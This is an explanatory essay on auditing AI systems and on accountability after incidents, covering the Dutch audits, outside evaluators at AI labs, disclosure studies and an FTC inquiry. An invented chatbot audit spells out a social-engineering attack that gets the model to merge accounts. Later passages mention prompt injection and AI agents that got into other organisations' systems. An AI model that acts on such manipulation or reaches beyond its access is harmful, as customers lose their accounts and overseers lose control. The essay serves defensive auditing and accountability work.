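Few auditors have published detailed results on AI systems in use. One that has is the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. Its 2021 report, *Understanding algorithms*, presented a framework for assessing algorithms. Its 2022 report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, applied that framework to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation.

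The court chose nine algorithms that were in current use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. Not all of them were AI in the usual sense. They included simple programs, such as the one that finds the right address for a traffic fine, and more complex ones, such as the police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecast where and when crime was likely.

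Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The security findings are the most relevant to attacks. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone with that access could corrupt or steal the data without having to fool a model.

The court also found that two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them was the National Office for Identity Data, whose algorithm judges whether passport photographs are good enough. The office had no way of its own to check those judgements. The police did not check the Crime Anticipation System for bias.

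The auditors checked the algorithms against a framework but did not try to break them. The audit is good evidence of weak controls at six organisations, but it does not show that the three algorithms that passed would resist evasion or poisoning.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. A wider review, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register. The court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk.

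The police stopped using the Crime Anticipation System in December 2025. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* attributes this to one of the police's regular evaluations and does not mention the audit, which appeared more than three years earlier. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but this is unproven.

Another Dutch inspection shows how auditors can find errors by recalculating results. In February 2026, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reported that an algorithm used to estimate whether suspects and offenders would reoffend contained swapped formulas. The inspectorate, which supervises the justice system, recalculated the results and found that the algorithm had misjudged the risk in roughly a quarter of cases. According to OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm*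 (2026), the errors dated back to 2018, and the probation service suspended the algorithm. No attacker was involved, but a reviewer who only confirmed that the service had a manual and a responsible manager could easily have missed the swapped formulas.

### An invented audit of a support chatbot

Suppose a mobile phone company has a support chatbot that can change the email address on a customer's account. The company hires an auditor, and they agree on the criterion that nobody may change an account's contact details through the chatbot without proving control of the current ones.

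They also agree that a single unauthorised change will count as a failure. Ordinary code can enforce this requirement, so the company has no good reason to tolerate even a small failure rate. The same threshold would be unrealistic for a requirement such as "the chatbot never gives misleading advice".

The threat model describes an attacker who knows the victim's name and phone number, has their own account, and can start as many chats as they like. The attacker cannot see the chatbot's code or instructions.

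The company hands over its security policy, an inventory listing two tools, a register of past incidents and a red team's report. The red team made 500 attempts and none succeeded, but the report covers version 3.1 and the company now runs version 3.4. The auditor compares the inventory with the chatbot's permissions and finds a third tool, which merges duplicate accounts. The billing team built it, the support team switched it on in version 3.3, and each team thinks the other is responsible for it.

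The auditor sets up 20 test accounts and tries 20 times on each to change the email address directly. All 400 attempts fail. These failures alone could not rule out a success rate of 0.7%. The tool's source code is better evidence, because it shows that the tool always sends a confirmation code to the old address and does not continue without that code. The auditor concludes that the tool meets the criterion.

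Then the auditor tries the merging tool, with ten attempts on each account. In each chat, the auditor claims to have opened two accounts by mistake and asks the chatbot to combine them. This works in 14 of the 200 attempts, spread across 6 of the 20 accounts, and the merged account keeps the attacker's email address. The tool doesn't check whether both accounts belong to the same person. It relies on the model to do that, and the model sometimes approves the merge on the basis of the false claim.

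To test the logs, the auditor gives staff the time of one successful attack and asks them to explain what happened. They can find the merge and both account numbers, but they cannot tell what the attacker wrote because the company deletes conversations after 24 hours. In the risk register, the head of support has accepted the risk that the chatbot may give wrong advice, but nobody has accepted the risk that it may give away an account.

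American government auditors usually build a finding from four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The auditor adds the action needed and a test for closing the finding:

| Part | Written finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Nobody may change contact details through the chatbot without proving control of the existing details. |
| Condition | Not met in version 3.4. The auditor took over 6 of 20 test accounts through the merging tool, with 14 successes in 200 attempts. |
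| Cause | The tool does not verify ownership. The company did not repeat its threat model or its red-team test when it added the tool, and no team owns it. |
| Effect | An outsider who knows a customer's name and phone number could take over the account, read the bills and lock the customer out. |
| Action | Switch off the tool today. Before restoring it, require a confirmation code from both accounts and name an owner. Keep conversations that lead to a change of account for six months. |
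| Test for closing | The auditor reads the new code, then repeats the 14 successful attacks and tries new ones. |

The finding does not give the chatbot an overall robustness score, because a combined figure for both tools (14 successes in 600 attempts, or about 2.3%) would overstate the risk of the safe tool and understate that of the dangerous one. The auditor should also search the company's records for merges since version 3.3, in case someone else found the weakness first.

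### How much should an auditor see, and who decides?

The auditor in this example needed permissions, code and test accounts that only the company could provide. The company also chose and paid the auditor. Developers of the most advanced models face the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced new arrangements with outside assessors.

When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's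 call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text of reports.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* report METR's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

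| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
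| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR's terms are clearly better for an auditor. An auditor who can look around freely may find a tool missing from the inventory, while one who receives selected material depends on the company to know what is relevant. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors in OpenAI's scheme had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered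 that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for assessors, so not all of them get the same terms as METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and normally cannot see the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the design because assessors may also work for other companies.

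Who pays the assessor is a separate problem. Anthropic's conditions for independence rule out assessors who hold shares in the company, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but laws and professional rules limit what those auditors can overlook. AI assessors have no comparable rules, so an assessor that publishes an embarrassing report has little protection against losing the next contract.

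Deployers also won't learn much about prompt injection from these arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors' subjects, which mostly concern whether the models themselves misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture includes adversarial testing, but a phone company would still have to test its own chatbot with its own tools.

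### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Critics of audits complain that a company can pass by producing the right documents, whether or not its system is secure. Some audit schemes give grounds for this complaint. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, has a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports have been "completed and recorded". A company could truthfully tick it even if its system had failed every test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has similar items on whether procedures exist and whether red teaming is formalised.

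BSI warns that an AIC4 report does not necessarily mean that a service is robust enough for a customer's purpose. BSI does not select the auditors or review their reports, and it says the extent to which anyone can audit robustness is an open question.

Defenders of process audits can reply that bad processes cause real failures. Cline, for example, left a warning unanswered and didn't test a key after supposedly revoking it. An auditor could have caught both without attacking a model. The Dutch organisations that did not know who could access their algorithms had a serious security problem regardless of how their models scored.

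They can also point out that a required score is easy to game. If a law demanded an attack success rate below 2%, a provider could meet it by testing only old attacks and trying each one once. Defences that adaptive attackers later broke would have passed such a test. An auditor may learn more from how the provider chose its attackers than from the score.

Both replies are good reasons to audit processes, but neither justifies treating a process certificate as proof of robustness. The phone company had a policy, an inventory, a clean red-team report and a signed acceptance of risk, and an auditor who merely collected these documents might have passed it. The auditor found the fault by comparing the documents with the running system and then attacking it. Customers should therefore check that an audit report includes at least one important test that the auditor ran or repeated, and that it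 gives the version tested and the number of attempts.

Regulators may come to require such tests. Under a German draft law, BSI and the Federal Network Agency would jointly write binding rules for technical tests of high-risk AI systems' cybersecurity. BSI (2026) discussed the draft in a statement to parliament in March.

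## Do incident records make anyone accountable?

An incident record makes someone accountable only if it shows what went wrong, someone with authority reads it and works out who was responsible, and that person or company faces a consequence. The Instagram takeovers met about half of these conditions. Meta described the faulty address check to state attorneys general, who can sue companies, but none is publicly known to have sued over it.

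### What companies tell their investors

Researchers can use US securities filings to test whether people with power over a company learn about incidents. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sell their shares in response, and the SEC can act against a company whose filings mislead.

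Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks mentioned in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or attacks on AI systems. A human coder checked samples and mostly agreed with the sorting.

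For 1,901 incidents, the company had published an annual report before the incident and another regular report after it. The researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the relevant type of risk:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

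Companies left out the type of risk less often for attacks than for most other harms. They left it out in 30% to 42% of incidents involving security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems, compared with 98% of those involving disinformation and other harms to society as a whole.

However, a general sentence about flawed AI was enough to count as disclosure, even if the company did not admit that an incident had happened. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

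Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched the filings of 21 listed companies for 307 incidents involving them, covering the 12 months after each incident. The filings identified four of the incidents (1.3%) and described a directly related legal consequence of three more. These disclosures mostly involved large losses or formal legal proceedings, such as a $478 million impact from General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise. The two studies both suggest that an investor who reads only the filings will learn about almost none of the incidents, though the studies are not fully independent because both use the AI Incident Database.

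The larger study dates an incident from the start of the harm where it can, and the Instagram takeovers show a weakness in this method. The study counts the takeovers as disclosed both before and after they began. Meta's quarterly report of 30 April 2026 mentioned prompt injection, but it could not have been a response to the attack, because Meta discovered the attack a month later. Where the researchers knew both the start of the harm and the date in the incident databases, the database date was typically 117 days later, which is longer than the gap between two quarterly reports. Some companies that seem to have ignored an incident may therefore not have known about it yet. This does not explain the main result, since 47% of incidents still had no matching disclosure when the researchers used the database dates.

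The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A company that omits an incident has not necessarily broken the law, because an incident that devastates one person may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

A company can still face legal action if its filing describes a risk as hypothetical after the harm has happened. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this kind over its warnings about the misuse of user data. A dated incident record could help prove such a case. But Allmendinger and colleagues note that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, although the SEC can enforce the duty to disclose. A company that fears investor lawsuits may therefore find it safer to leave a risk out than to describe it badly.

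### Who takes responsibility?

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied how people and organisations reacted to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from a developer or deployer. Only five were official statements the organisation had volunteered. The others were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or comments requested by a journalist or regulator.

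Richards and colleagues found that official statements such as Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what the organisation had learned or would do differently.

Other organisations shifted the blame to customers or suppliers. When a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer replied that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles under the names of invented, AI-generated authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

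Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who was responsible does not make a response more likely. When one organisation has both developed and deployed a system, there is little doubt about whom to ask. Such cases made up about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of the 48 with tagged responses, a shortfall of about six incidents that could be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer seemed to get more responses, but these came from people demanding action, such as parents whose daughters' classmates had shared fake nude images. The study shows fairly clearly that companies rarely volunteer an explanation, but it is much weaker evidence that being identifiable makes them less likely to give one.

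It also offers tentative evidence, based on only two cases, that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay, but when it harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month.

### Dividing the blame among attacker, provider and deployer

Allmendinger and colleagues found no named AI company in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use. That category mostly covers people who use AI against others, for example in deepfake scams, where nobody may know which program made the fake. The study puts attacks *on* AI systems in a separate category, so this figure does not show how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for them.

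When someone attacks an AI system, investigators often have the opposite problem. They know whose system failed but not who attacked it:

| Case | Attacker | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | Unidentified | Meta | Meta, which let its assistant start password resets without a working address check |
| Cline | Unidentified | Anthropic, whose model installed an unknown package in tests | Cline, which let the model run commands and left a warning unanswered |
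| Shanghai tax fraud | Two people, whom prosecutors charged | Not named in public accounts | The tax authority, whose face check accepted a prepared video |

Criminal law deals with the attacker if the police can find them, but the attacker's guilt does not excuse a company that left an obvious weakness open.

It seems fair to put most of the responsibility on the provider or the deployer, whichever could have prevented the harm more easily. In Cline's case that was the deployer, because Cline could have stopped its bot from running commands by changing a setting, while no provider can make a model ignore every planted instruction. Microsoft, the provider, was better placed to prevent EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot, because customers could not see or repair the link filter that let the data out.

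This rule is harder to apply when each company knows only part of what happened. A provider can change a model's behaviour, or a deployer can add a dangerous tool, without telling the other. Deployers also seem to be worse than providers at anticipating AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving systems they provided, but in only 24% of incidents involving systems they only deployed. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language model. If a shop's chatbot harms a customer, the shop could therefore blame the model while the model's provider does not respond.

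### When publicity changes what companies do

Two studies from outside AI security show that publishing a record can improve conduct. The first concerns American mines, whose inspection results the federal mine safety agency has published online since 2000. In 2010, Congress also required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Because the information was already public, researchers could measure the effect of reporting it directly to investors.

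Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners were legally required to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners were not. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. Afterwards, official notices of safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9%.

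Investors were probably part of the reason. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Managers therefore had a financial reason to avoid another announcement.

The second study followed up a 2018 audit of face analysis systems called Gender Shades. The audit publicly named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose systems misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' systems and found that all three had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.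 The comparison can't prove that the publicity caused the improvement, because there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, but the timing makes it likely.

Unlike most AI incident records, both examples let readers compare companies and see who was responsible. Government inspectors visited the mines at least twice a year and wrote the records to a common standard, and the auditors of the face-analysis systems ran the same test on every company. Because readers could already see who was responsible, publicity only had to supply the consequence. A collection of news stories about chatbots doesn't allow such a comparison, however widely it is published.

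Public pressure is also less able to improve resistance to attack than accuracy on a fixed set of photographs, because a company can block the attacks in a published test and remain vulnerable to new ones. Publicity probably works better for correcting plain faults, such as a support tool that resets passwords without checking the address.

Companies that changed course after AI incidents have often done so under pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than because of incident records, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. They give the example of Meta, which shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.

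### Why companies avoid writing things down

A detailed record of harm is useful to people who sue over the harm. In the United States, someone who sues can usually demand relevant documents from the other side. Suppose an engineer at the furniture shop writes after the leak, "The email tool accepted any address, and I warned about this in March." The shop needs this information to prevent another leak, but a customer's lawyer would also be eager to read it to a jury.

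McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the risk of legal liability has kept companies from sharing incidents with the AI Incident Database, which he founded. He thinks the problem is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending the outcome. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

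This advice would probably make products safer, but it could also reduce accountability. If the lawyers turn the engineer's note into an instruction to "restrict email recipients", the shop will fix the tool, but the customers may never learn that someone had warned the shop. McGregor bases his explanation on his experience and legal reasoning, not on measurements. Companies might report just as little without the threat of lawsuits, because reporting takes time and is embarrassing.

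The law could give a company a financial reason to report a leak, but only if the fine for hiding it is large enough. Suppose that reporting the leak would cost the shop $50,000 in claims and legal fees. If the shop stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the leak comes out anyway, and the shop would then pay the $50,000 plus the fine. Silence costs 10% of that total on average, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $450,000.

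Lawmakers could raise the fine that high or change the other numbers instead. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $10,000, a fine of just over $50,000 would be enough. The same fine would be enough without legal protection if the chance of discovery rose from 10% to 50%, for instance because the mail provider kept its own log. Independent logs can therefore encourage honest reporting even if nobody reads most of them.

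### What aviation protects, and what it investigates

Aviation is the usual model for encouraging people to report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. McGregor attributes the success of aviation reporting to a culture that treats the first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish.

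Besides collecting voluntary reports, aviation has specialist investigators who examine the evidence after a serious accident and publish the causes. AI has no equivalent body with access to companies' logs. Even if an AI company reported a leak without fear of punishment, nobody would necessarily check its account.

Protection from punishment also needs limits when someone has attacked a system. It makes sense to protect an employee who admits approving a harmful email by mistake, since the shop needs to hear about it and punishment would only teach others to keep quiet. The case for protecting a company that ignored a private warning for weeks is much weaker.

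*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, CSET, 2024) recommends requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and accepting reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases. The paper cites American healthcare, where voluntary reporting left gaps and produced data that researchers could not compare, and cybersecurity, where the government has moved from voluntary standards towards compulsory reports.

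The channel for the public would be particularly useful for attacks that victims notice first, such as the Instagram takeovers. But the investigating agency would probably add the most to accountability, because it could establish what the provider and the deployer each did and publish its findings. It would need the power to demand logs, and companies would resist if plaintiffs could then use everything it found.

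Congress may start with a less ambitious bill. H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where they already have experience and face less political opposition. That would put attacks on AI systems ahead of most other AI harms.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

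The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating safety incidents at AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and became public on 30 September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory agreement at the White House the day before.

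On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each about 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

The incidents behind the inquiry mostly involved AI agents that got into other organisations' systems, so the inquiry is not directly about attacks on AI. But the FTC could use the same powers after an attack. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the FTC has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A company that advertised a secure support assistant and then let strangers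 use it to take over accounts might face a similar case.

Unlike journalists and investors, the FTC can demand internal records, such as logs. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, and that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause. It is difficult for a developer to blame the model when logs show that it was following instructions.

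After a prompt injection, the log would be less conclusive. It would also show an agent following instructions, but instructions written by a criminal. The FTC would then have to decide whether the company's protections had been reasonable, based on records of its permissions, tests and earlier warnings.

The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC may only want METR's evidence, but outside evaluators might still become more careful about what they put in writing if they expect investigators to ask for it. The problem McGregor describes at companies would then extend to the people who check them.

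As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, so the inquiry had burdened both companies without penalizing them. On the day of the demand for testimony, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. This fits Chincholikar and Chawla's finding that incidents tend to appear in securities filings once they have legal or financial consequences. If Anthropic completes the sale, it will have to update investors regularly on its risks, including those from attacks on its models.
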